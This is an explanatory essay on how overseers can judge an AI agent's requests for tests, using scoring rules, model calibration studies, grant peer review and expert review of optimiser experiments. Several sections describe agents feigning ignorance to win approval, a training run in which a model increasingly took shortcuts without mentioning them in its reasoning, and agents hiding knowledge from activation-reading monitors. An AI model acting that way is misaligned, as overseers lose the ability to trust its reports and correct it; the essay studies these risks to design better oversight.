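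### What carries over to tests

Unlike Tong's operator, who trusts the robot's proposal too much, an overseer who refuses a good test trusts the agent's doubt too little. She may have reason to distrust it, but a request can be useful without being perfectly reliable. In the hidden-defect example, the agent has worrying evidence in 1 project out of 100, and in that project a $2,000 test is worth $100,000. That is enough to pay for 50 tests, so even if the agent also asks for tests without good reason, approving every request is worthwhile until it asks in more than half of all projects. An agent trained only on approval could well end up asking in all of them.

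An overseer who trusts too much is also more likely to correct the mistake than one who trusts too little. Tong shows that an operator who keeps allowing grabs will eventually learn from the results. In the warehouse, she would learn from a single grab at the broken shelf. Nine times out of ten it causes an accident that could not happen at a sound shelf, and even the mildest outcome would raise her estimate from 30% to 46%. An overseer who refuses a test gets no result to learn from, unless the defect later reaches customers.

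Tong's robot can also ask the operator even when it expects her to ignore the request. It accepts a loss of 100 now so that she takes the hazard into account next time. An agent could similarly record its doubts even if it expects a refusal, so that the overseer can review them if something goes wrong.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Instead of asking the agent whether it is unsure, the overseer can ask for a probability and penalise it for being wrong. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is lowest on average when the forecaster states the probability it really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score:

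penalty = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the legal limit is above a certain level. If it says 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 50% would raise this to 0.25, and saying 99% to about 0.29.

The overseer can ask for this forecast before she decides on the purchase. An agent that knows the limit then expects no penalty if it says so and a penalty of 0.25 if it feigns ignorance by reporting 50%. The question has to be about the limit itself. If she instead asks for the agent's best guess and the chance that the guess is right, the agent can give a limit it knows to be wrong, report a 0% chance that it is right, and get a perfect score while appearing to know nothing.

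A proper scoring rule also stops working if the forecast affects something else the agent is rewarded for. Suppose that appearing unsure adds 3 points to the rating for the purchase. Pretending to be unsure then lowers the agent's total reward only if the overseer multiplies the Brier penalty by more than 12, since 12 × 0.25 = 3.

The short-sighted training that Farquhar and colleagues propose could help. If the agent makes its forecast in one step and proposes the purchase in the next, and training rewards the first step only for accuracy, the agent gains nothing by distorting its forecast to make the purchase look better. This depends on the agent ignoring later steps, which Byrnes doubts it would do.

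Scoring a forecast also requires someone to find out the answer. If the overseer buys the standard only when the agent seems unsure, she can't score its other forecasts. She could buy it for a random 1 in 20 of those other forecasts and multiply the penalties by 20 to make up for the ones she doesn't score. This is practical for documents but not for experiments that each take a month. Because scoring brings facts from the outside world back into training, the questions should be about things the agent can't influence, such as the text of an existing standard.

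### When the agent is wrong about what it knows

A scoring rule can remove an agent's reason to lie, but an honest agent may still misjudge its own knowledge. Recent measurements suggest that language models often overestimate theirs.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each, then tried to solve them all. The researchers removed problems that were unclear, already solved or badly worded, leaving 87. The model's average stated chance of success on these was 61.7%, but it solved 9, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 50% every time.

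The model's stated probabilities were still useful for ranking problems. About 71% of the time, it gave a problem it solved a higher probability than one it failed to solve. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. An overseer might therefore learn more by asking an agent to rank its doubts than by asking how large each one is.

This is a hard test of self-knowledge, because nobody could be sure which of these problems were within reach. The model also chose the problems itself, so it was more likely to pick ones it had underestimated. It should be easier to judge whether an agent knows a legal limit.

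But overconfidence also appears on questions with known answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of models that answer questions as agents, compared each model's stated confidence in its answers with its accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 roughly matched its accuracy when the evidence was clean, but the model was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

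A gap of this size would change the decision in the lidar case. Suppose an agent is 98% sure that it remembers the limit, and a mistake would cost $5,000 in redesign. The agent would value the standard at 0.02 × $5,000 = $100, so if it were honest it would not ask to spend $225 on it. If the agent is really right only 82% of the time, the standard is worth $900. The agent therefore never proposes a purchase it should make, even though it has been honest and the overseer has not refused anything.

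An overseer who knows the size of the error can correct for it by treating this model's 98% as 82%. She would need a separate correction for each model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 leading models with the Brier rule and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random but stated its confidence correctly. She would also need to repeat the measurement after further training, since ratings that reward expressions of doubt could change how often the model is right when it reports 98% confidence.

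Correction fails completely if a model reports the same confidence whatever it knows. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that small language models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, come close to doing this. When asked simply for a percentage, they report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than its stated confidence does. So a model's internal workings can contain information about its uncertainty that is missing from its statements.

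### Checking past requests against results

The overseer can also keep a record of what happened after earlier requests. If an agent often says that it doesn't know something important, but what it learns rarely changes its plans, she can give its next request less weight.

Such a record can take a long time to become informative. In the defect example, an honest agent, which asks only when it has evidence, finds a defect in 10% of its tests, while one that asks every time finds a defect in 0.1%. If the first 20 tests find nothing, the agent could still be honest, because an honest agent would have such a run 12% of the time. That figure falls below 1% only after 44 tests, which cost $88,000. Finding a defect is much more informative, because each test is 100 times as likely to find one if the agent is honest.

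The overseer could ask for one design before the purchase of the laser standard and another after it, and compare the two. But an agent that already knows the limit could propose an unlawful design first and then correct it, which would make the standard look valuable. She would be harder to fool if she asked a copy of the agent for its best design in a separate exchange, without mentioning any purchase.

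The overseer also has to decide whether the record should affect training. If she uses it only to inform her own judgement, the agent's incentives stay the same, and an agent trained on her ratings will learn which kinds of request she has come to trust. If she rewards requests for turning out well, she gives up some of the protection of judging steps in advance.

### Training against written reasoning

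Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer who reads it might learn that an agent already knows the legal limit. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates that this reasoning is not a complete record, even without pressure from the overseer's ratings. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make the record less complete.

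Google found evidence of this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without this penalty on the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same.

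The same thing could happen to statements about knowledge. Suppose the overseer penalizes a purchase whenever the agent's reasoning shows that it already knows the limit. Training could teach the agent to stop asking for documents it doesn't need, or to stop writing down that it knows the limit. The second change may well be easier to learn. If the agent learned it, the overseer would see fewer contradictions and wrongly conclude that the agent had become more honest. This is an extrapolation, since Google's run concerned shortcuts rather than claims of ignorance, but in both cases the reward depends on text that the model can change without changing what it does.

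The overseer could protect the reasoning by not letting it affect her ratings. She could read it only after training is over, when the agent proposes a test, or use it to audit a sample of past requests without feeding the findings back into training. She would then have to approve some purchases during training that she could have shown to be unnecessary.

### Reading uncertainty from internal activity

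A more direct approach is to look for the agent's knowledge in its activations, the numbers a language model computes while it works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic considers this increasingly urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

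*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's activations into text. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. Leaving important information out of the description should make the reconstruction less accurate.

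Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases where the model's activations indicated that it thought it was being tested, although it didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. An overseer needs something similar in the lidar case, where the agent may know the limit but not mention it.

But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could include a plausible detail that the activation doesn't support, or omit information that the activation contains. If the tool produces the correct legal limit while the agent claims not to know it, the overseer has good reason to doubt the claim. If the tool produces no limit, the agent may still know it. As with the agent's own statements, evidence of knowledge is easier to find than evidence of ignorance.

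Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are proving practical and that Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. At a gate, an overseer could use them to choose which requests to investigate. Using them to set training rewards would be riskier, because the agent might learn to keep its knowledge in a form the tools can't read, just as the model in Google's run learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

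## What grant review shows about judging experiments in advance

A scientist who applies for a grant is in much the same position as an agent that asks to run a test. Nobody has seen the results of the experiments she proposes, and her case for them depends partly on things only she knows, such as a pilot study that failed in an interesting way. A panel of other scientists has to forecast how valuable the experiments will be. Panels have done this for decades, and researchers have compared many of their forecasts with the outcomes.

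Most of this evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its main grant for scientists who run their own laboratories, the R01, pays for several years of work on one project. A committee of specialists scores the applications, and NIH converts each score into a percentile, where 0 is best. It then funds applications roughly in order of percentile until the money runs out.

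In each decision, a panel approves or rejects one project. But a scientist who fails to win grants may have to close her laboratory, so over a career the panels' preferences also affect what she thinks of proposing, much as a training reward would.

### Whether scores predict results

Two economists compared the scores of 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with what the grants produced. They compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier publications, grants, experience and institution. A grant with a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) led on average to 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents, and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. The committees had apparently learned something from the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show, and their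 scores were especially informative about rare successes.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

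The economists adjusted the citations for the year of the award, which Fang and colleagues could not do. The two analyses are still compatible, because with more than 100,000 grants even a weak relationship shows up clearly in the averages, although it is little help in choosing between two good applications.

An overseer who picks the better of two closely matched proposals only 54% of the time would be unreliable at deciding which to approve. Her ratings might still be useful in training, which averages over many of them, as Lindner pointed out in defence of MONA. It would take about 600 comparisons to distinguish her judgement from chance.

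Both analyses leave out the applications that NIH rejected. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones, and suggest that NIH could choose among the top 20% by lottery. This supports the view that overseers are more reliable at stopping bad tests than at picking the best one.

### How much reviewers agree

A first check on a reviewer's score is whether another reviewer would give the same one. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in their scores or their written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

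*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they converted the number of weaknesses into a score. The problem is partly that people use the rating scale differently. Two overseers could see the same three flaws in a proposed experiment, and one might give it 8 out of 10 while the other gives it 5.

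Discussion can make a panel look more reliable than it is. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presents results from a companion experiment that measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Each panel's members had converged on conclusions that other panels did not share. A group of overseers, or an overseer and her AI assistants, could become confident about a test in the same way.

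The largest recent analysis is less discouraging. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?* and used 89,284 of them in their main analysis. Differences between applications accounted for 18% to 29% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores, depending on the funder, and for 50% to 65% of the variation in each application's average score across its reviewers. By the standard formula, it would take about 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 75%, which researchers commonly consider good.

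Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing the most erratic reviewers would not help much. Most of the disagreement was specific to an application or had no identifiable source.

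Reviewers may also agree more easily on what to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time for poor applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. This is partly because the range of fundable scores was narrow, so a small difference could put one reviewer's score inside it and the other's outside. The scores themselves differed more for the poor applications than for the top-scoring ones.

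Grant reviewers do sometimes agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015) describes a European Union programme in which experts, usually in groups of three, agreed closely even before discussing a proposal.

If reviewers' errors are independent, an overseer can reduce them by averaging more ratings. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the reviewers share, and there is a theoretical reason to expect such an error.

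### Whose beliefs decide

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, explain how grant panels can reject worthwhile experiments even if every reviewer reasons correctly. They assume that scientists value an experiment for how much it improves beliefs. As with the value of information, a scientist averages this improvement over the possible results, weighting each by its probability. The average depends on whose beliefs she uses to predict the result and whose beliefs she wants to change.

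Their example is an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Every scientist in the field is already almost certain of the answer, but 70% think there is no life and 30% think there is. Scientists who are surprised by the result value what they learn at 1, and the rest value it at 0.

| Who values the experiment | Whose beliefs predict the result | Whose beliefs should change | Value |
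|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist who is only curious | Her own | Her own | 0 |
| A scientist who wants to publish | Her own | Her peers' | 0.3 if she expects no life, 0.7 if she expects life |
| A reviewer who wants to learn something | The reviewer's | The reviewer's | 0 |
| A reviewer who wants the field to learn something | The reviewer's | The field's | 0.42 on average |

The last figure is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, because 70% of reviewers expect the result to surprise 30% of the field and the other 30% expect it to surprise 70%.

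A scientist who expects to find life has a strong reason to do the experiment if a journal will judge the result. If she is right, the result will surprise 70% of her peers, and they will be able to see it for themselves. If she needs a grant first, the reviewers predict the result using their own beliefs, so her private knowledge doesn't raise her score. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that she should propose what the reviewers find informative, whatever she believes.

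The earlier example of the new design shows how this changes which experiment a scientist chooses. Suppose the reviewers give the design a 10% chance of working and the applicant has evidence that puts it at 40%. In their own numerical example, Gross and Bergstrom measure beliefs with the Brier score. On that measure, a conclusive result is worth the square of how far it moves someone's belief. If the design works, the reviewers move from 0.1 to 1, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. If it fails, they move from 0.1 to 0, which is worth 0.1² = 0.01. Then:

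value the reviewers expect = 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09

value the applicant expects = 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33

Suppose she could instead study a question on which everyone, including her, thinks both answers are equally likely. Everyone would value that experiment at 0.25. If her reward depends on the result, she tests the new design, because 0.33 is more than 0.25. If she needs approval in advance, she proposes the other experiment, because the reviewers value it at 0.25 and the new design at only 0.09.

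The reviewers are right on average, as with the perfect test in the earlier example, because an applicant with discouraging evidence would expect a value below 0.09.

But rewarding results doesn't encourage scientists to test every unlikely idea. Most experiments are not conclusive, and peers who are nearly certain an idea is wrong will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. In the model, a scientist who wants to publish is most attracted to an experiment where she is certain of the answer and her peers mostly, but not completely, believe the opposite.

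Gross and Bergstrom also find that reviewers choose different experiments when they judge by what they would learn themselves than when they judge by what the field would learn. They prove that, for conclusive experiments and a fixed average belief, disagreement among reviewers lowers an experiment's score if they judge by their own learning and raises it if they judge by the field's. In the Mars example, a panel of reviewers who each considered only their own learning would never settle the dispute. Funders often don't tell reviewers which way to judge.

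An overseer can make the same mistake by asking what a test would teach her instead of what it might teach the agent. This distinction resembles the one between the two strictest kinds of approval that Farquhar and colleagues describe.

The model describes incentives and doesn't determine whether the applicant or the reviewers are right. If the applicant's 40% is wishful thinking, the reviewers are right to ignore it. The model also treats each choice as a single event, whereas real scientists build up a record that shows whether their hunches tend to be good.

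Choosing papers by their results encourages scientists to report selectively and to search their data for anything publishable, practices that closely resemble reward hacking. To discourage this, some journals now accept papers based on their design, before anyone has collected the data. Gross and Bergstrom expect review of designs to favour cautious experiments, as grant review does, but they cite an analysis in which papers accepted this way compared favourably with ordinary ones on a range of measures. Journals therefore face a choice similar to the one Farquhar and colleagues describe, between limiting hacks and rewarding unexpected discoveries.

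### Whether panels mark down novel work

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real competition at an American medical school. Applicants submitted 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system, and the best 12 won $2,500 each. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which produced 2,130 scores between 1 and 10. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

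Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. The nearest evaluators scored proposals about 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones, and because evaluators were assigned at random, their expertise must have caused the difference. Using only the closest experts would have moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking on average. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws, while a proposal's merits are easier for everyone to see.

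This matters more when an overseer approves or refuses each test than when her ratings are used for training. An expert who rates every test one point lower will refuse more of them, but her ratings will still favour the better ones. The researchers found signs that the experts' rankings were more meaningful than those of larger, less expert groups, especially for the best proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues also measured novelty by counting how many of a proposal's pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Slightly novel proposals scored higher, but very novel ones scored lower, by an amount comparable to the effect of expertise. They could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that the most novel proposals may really have been less promising.

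Reviewers can also become more cautious when they see each other's opinions. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, cite a field experiment by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues to suggest that negative opinions from fellow reviewers lower an evaluator's score more than positive ones raise it. If so, a bold experiment that half the panel loves and half dislikes would score lower after discussion than one that everyone finds acceptable, even if both started with the same average.

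### Whether panels mark down risky work

Azoulay and Greenblatt's study covers 103,164 funding periods of R01 grants between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed about 45% of them. The researchers used the papers from each period to calculate four measures of how risky the research was, then compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth, allowing for differences between the scientists, institutions and fields.

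| Sign of risk in the papers | Difference in renewal rate, riskiest tenth minus safest tenth |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | −9.5 percentage points |
| Later research cites a paper but not the work it built on | −11.1 percentage points |
| Topics are far from the scientist's earlier work | −6.9 percentage points |
| Topics are far from those of other scientists in the field | −4.0 percentage points |

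Novel research, by contrast, was more likely to win renewal. This seems to conflict with the medical school experiment, but the two studies measured novelty differently. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted combinations of keywords that had first appeared in the previous three years, so a new topic that was already fashionable would count as novel. Boudreau and colleagues counted combinations that nobody had published before. Reviewers may like new topics that other scientists have started to take seriously and be more wary of those that nobody has tried.

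The evidence about risk is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. When a panel considers a renewal, it can see what the scientist did with the first grant. A wide gap between her best and worst papers may mean some of her experiments failed, and the panel may be reacting to those failures rather than to the risk of the next project. The researchers also didn't see the applications, so they couldn't tell which scientists NIH had turned down and which had never applied for renewal. They present their results as correlations.

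The study checked whether panels were punishing scientists for departing from their original proposals. The penalty for moving into new topics was about the same when the proposal had announced the move. Even when one panel had approved the change in advance, a later panel tended to treat it less favourably.

Azoulay (2023) recommended that NIH use its confidential records of all applications to find out whether a similar penalty exists when scientists first apply. He also proposed randomised trials of different ways to review grants. Either would test reviewers' advance judgement more directly than renewals do.

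NIH has special programmes for risky research, but in 2021 they made only 106 awards, about 1.4% of the number of R01-type grants. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) doubt that such programmes can achieve much unless funders also change how panels judge proposals. They point out that scientists use the R21, a smaller NIH grant, to prepare for an R01 application. This gives scientists a reason to choose experiments that will quickly produce something to publish.

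The economists' study of NIH scores offers some evidence against the idea that panels systematically reject potential breakthroughs, because the relationship between scores and results was strongest for the most-cited papers. But the study could include only grants that NIH had funded. If panels rejected the boldest proposals, or scientists never submitted them, the scores could still rank the rest well.

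Some scientists seem to hold back. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of scientists who had received rapid funding for COVID-19 research. Of these, 78% said that with steady, unrestricted funding they would change their research "a lot", and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely. Counting refusals would miss the proposals these scientists never wrote, just as it would miss the tests an agent has learned not to request.

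### Misjudgement, dislike of risk and doubt about the applicant

Suppose an applicant says that her project costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth $10 million. On average it returns $1 million, so it is worth funding. A panel might refuse it for any of three reasons:

- It may misjudge the project's value. If it thinks the breakthrough would be worth only $3 million, it expects a return of $300,000.
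- It may dislike risk. It could accept all her figures and still prefer a project that costs the same and is certain to return $800,000.
- It may doubt the applicant. If similar applicants have promised a 10% chance and succeeded 3% of the time, the panel also expects $300,000, and it is right to refuse unless it can tell that she is more reliable than they were.

The refusal looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A better explanation of the science could correct the misjudgement, and a funder could tell its panels to ignore risk, but neither would remove a well-founded doubt about the applicant.

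The medical school experiment is the best evidence of misjudgement, because the evaluators' scores depended on how close a proposal was to their own work, which has nothing to do with its quality. The proposals were anonymous, so doubts about particular people cannot explain why novel proposals scored lower. But the evaluators may have thought that very ambitious proposals tend to promise too much, whoever writes them.

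Azoulay and Greenblatt offer further evidence that panels undervalue risky work. Among grants that NIH renewed, papers from the riskier ones were cited more often in patents, which suggests that risky projects had to meet a higher standard. For one of the four measures, the relationship reversed when they controlled for how productive the first grant had been. Comparing averages is also an imperfect test, because a higher standard should be most visible among grants that barely won renewal, and the average includes many that would have won under any standard.

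A large funder has little reason to avoid risk, because successes and failures average out over thousands of projects, but its officials answer to politicians who may prefer steady results. Reviewers may be more willing to take risks than the funding system they work in. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects with different sets of review scores. The researchers tended to prefer projects that divided the reviewers, and this preference was strongest among those who knew most about the topic. It weakened when budgets were tight but didn't disappear. Agencies typically use the average score, which ignores disagreement. An overseer who averages several ratings of a proposed test also loses the information about how much the raters disagreed.

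Applicants have better reasons than funders to avoid risk. In posts about another paper he wrote with Gross, Bergstrom explains that a funder can spread its risk over many projects but a scientist usually can't. Nobody can fully insure her against failure, because outsiders can't tell bad luck from a lack of effort. An AI agent need not have this problem, since its developer can train it on average results and it has no salary to lose. If it learns to avoid risky tests, the more likely cause is that the ratings favoured safe ones.

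Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that, on most of their measures, the penalty for risk was larger for scientists with their first R01 grant and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although there were too few members for a precise estimate. This pattern fits doubt about the applicant, since a panel has less reason to trust an unusual plan from someone with no record.

Azoulay and Greenblatt read this finding differently. They think a funder should tolerate more risk when it knows little about a scientist or a field, because it has more to learn from funding them. Both readings can be partly right. Funding an unknown scientist teaches the funder something, but the funder may also be right to expect less from her project. Data on renewals can't determine how much of the penalty is excessive.

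An agent's overseer can largely remove any dislike of risk by scoring tests by their average benefit, and she can reduce misjudgement by asking more people or spending longer on each proposal. She may still doubt that the agent knows what it says it knows, and a grant panel that withholds money from an unknown scientist has not solved that problem either.

### How grants differ from an agent's tests

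Grant panels judge whole projects. An R01 proposal covers years of work, and the scientist can change her experiments as she learns without asking the panel. A programming agent's test may take only seconds, and predicting whether it will find a bug is much easier than predicting how often a five-year project will be cited. The weak predictions in grant review therefore probably understate how well an overseer could judge small, familiar tests in advance. They are a better guide to how well an overseer could judge a month-long experiment.

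Grant applications also compete for a fixed amount of money. NIH may reject a project that is well worth its cost because another looks better, so a low success rate doesn't show that panels undervalue experiments. An overseer can approve every test that seems worthwhile, as long as there are enough resources for all of them. She doesn't have to distinguish a proposal at the tenth percentile from one at the eleventh, which is the kind of judgement panels make least reliably.

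Scientists also need publishable results, so they have a reason to discard useless ideas before applying, unlike the indifferent agent Byrnes describes. Grant review therefore can't show what would happen if the proposals came from an agent that cared only about the panel's score.

Researchers who study grants see results mainly for funded projects, so they can find out how often an approved project disappointed but seldom how often a rejected one would have succeeded. Even for funded projects, citations are a rough measure of value, because an experiment that saves other scientists from a dead end may get very few. An overseer of an AI agent could learn about the tests she rejects with little effort, by running a random sample of the harmless ones and checking how many were worth running.

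## How experts judge experiments chosen by machines

Judging experiments proposed by a program is closer to overseeing an AI agent than reviewing grant proposals is. Grant reviewers trained much as the applicants did, while an expert reviewing a program's experiments has to judge choices that she might never have made and that often come without an explanation.

Many laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. After every trial, the program fits a statistical model to all the results so far. For each untried setting, the model gives an estimate of the result and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. An acquisition rule combines these two numbers into a score, and the program proposes the setting with the highest score. One common rule is the upper confidence bound:

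score = estimate + κ × uncertainty

The constant κ sets how much weight the program gives to uncertainty. Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction, and her best recipe so far yields 70%. Recipe A is a small variation on it, with an estimated yield of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Recipe B uses an unfamiliar solvent, with an estimated yield of 62% and a standard deviation of 10 points. If κ is 2, A scores 74 and B scores 82. The program therefore proposes B, although its estimated yield is 8 points lower and its estimated chance of beating 70% is only 21%.

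Another rule, expected improvement, is closer to the value of information. It is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, give the formula for exact measurements:

expected improvement = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − best) / σ

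Here μ is the estimate, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. The expected improvement is 0.80 points for recipe A and 1.20 points for recipe B, so this rule also picks B.

The chemist may accept the 62% estimate but think she knows the solvent well enough to put the standard deviation at 4 points. B's expected improvement is then only 0.03, so she would refuse B. She and the program disagree only about the uncertainty, like the overseer and the agent with an untried method in the earlier example of exploration.

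But the chemist can display the program's uncertainty as a number on a screen, and because nobody trains the program on her approval, its training does not reward exaggerating that number. The number can still be wrong, since the model usually has no information about chemistry beyond the results of the trials.

### Engineers and optimisers in a chip-making game

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which engineers and optimisers competed to develop a step in chip manufacturing. The players had to find settings, such as pressure, power and temperature, for a plasma that etches a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. They tested each set of settings, called a recipe, on a simulator instead of real equipment. Testing cost $1,000 per recipe, plus $1,000 per batch of recipes.

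The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. Three Bayesian optimisers, starting with no knowledge of the process, beat that figure in only 13 of 300 attempts. When the winning engineer started the work and then handed it over to an optimiser, the median cost fell to $52,000 with the best optimiser and the best moment for the handover. An earlier handover gave the optimiser too little guidance, while a later one added recipes that cost more than they were worth to the optimiser.

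The engineer also limited the range of settings the optimiser could search. A random recipe within that range was about 90 times as likely to meet the target as one from the full range, so the engineer contributed partly by ruling out unpromising experiments in advance.

An engineer with a veto would probably have saved money by rejecting many of the optimiser's early suggestions and lost money by rejecting its later ones. How much an overseer should defer can therefore change during a project.

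Kanarik and colleagues expected engineers to find it difficult to defer to the optimisers. The engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes, while the optimisers changed many at once without explanation. The optimisers also made exploratory choices that looked like sacrifices, whereas the engineers made steady progress. The researchers warn that engineers will have to resist intervening, because their interventions could unintentionally raise costs.

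This is a prediction, because the experiment didn't measure overrides. Once the engineer had handed over control, the optimiser made every choice, so the results don't show how many exploratory recipes an engineer would have rejected.

### Ways to include an expert's judgement

The simplest arrangement is a veto. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, proposes letting an expert override or reject the program's suggestion in every round or only in some. For example, she could review suggestions when several candidates have nearly the same score. By the program's estimate, little would be lost whichever she chose. She could also review them when the program's model is very uncertain. She would then be judging mainly exploratory suggestions, and if she tends to distrust these, her vetoes would remove the trials that would improve the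 model most.

Savage and del Rio Chanona instead let the expert choose from several experiments. Their program finds the experiment with the highest score, then adds alternatives that also score well but differ clearly from it and from each other. The expert sees each option's score and the predicted distribution of its results. Because every option has a high score, a poor choice wastes little. In their tests, choosers with no relevant knowledge did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and expert input led to good results sooner.

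If an expert tends to find every proposed experiment acceptable, offering her a menu could help because she has to compare the options. But this works partly because the optimiser's objective doesn't depend on which option she picks. An agent trained on her ratings could fill the menu with experiments that look good to her but aren't.

The expert's influence can also fade over time. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) describes a method that treats her preferences as evidence about which experiments are promising. The uncertainty it adds to this evidence grows with the square of the round number, so it adds 100 times as much in round 10 as in round 1. In the long run, the method should do at least as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, even if her preferences are deliberately misleading.

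This fits the chip-making game, where the engineer's knowledge was most useful at the start. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and a laboratory that can afford 100 trials may run out of money before it recovers from bad early advice. An ordinary veto has no such guarantee, because the expert can refuse the same kind of experiment indefinitely.

None of this work shows whether experts reject exploratory suggestions more often than other suggestions, or whether seeing the uncertainty makes them more willing to explore. Savage and del Rio Chanona give the chooser the predicted distributions as part of the method. To isolate the effect of seeing the uncertainty, researchers would have to show the same suggestions to two groups of experts and hide the uncertainty from one group.

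### Research ideas before and after execution

Language models can propose whole research projects. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports on 6,749 scientists who rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was novel. Social scientists tolerated more risk than life scientists.

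These preferences could discourage informative experiments, because testing an idea that is almost certainly true reveals little. A model trained in the study to predict the scientists' ratings did so up to 27% better than leading general models. An agent trained with such a model as its reward would probably learn the scientists' preference for familiar ideas as well as their expertise. But the ratings don't show whether the scientists were wrong, because nobody carried out the ideas.

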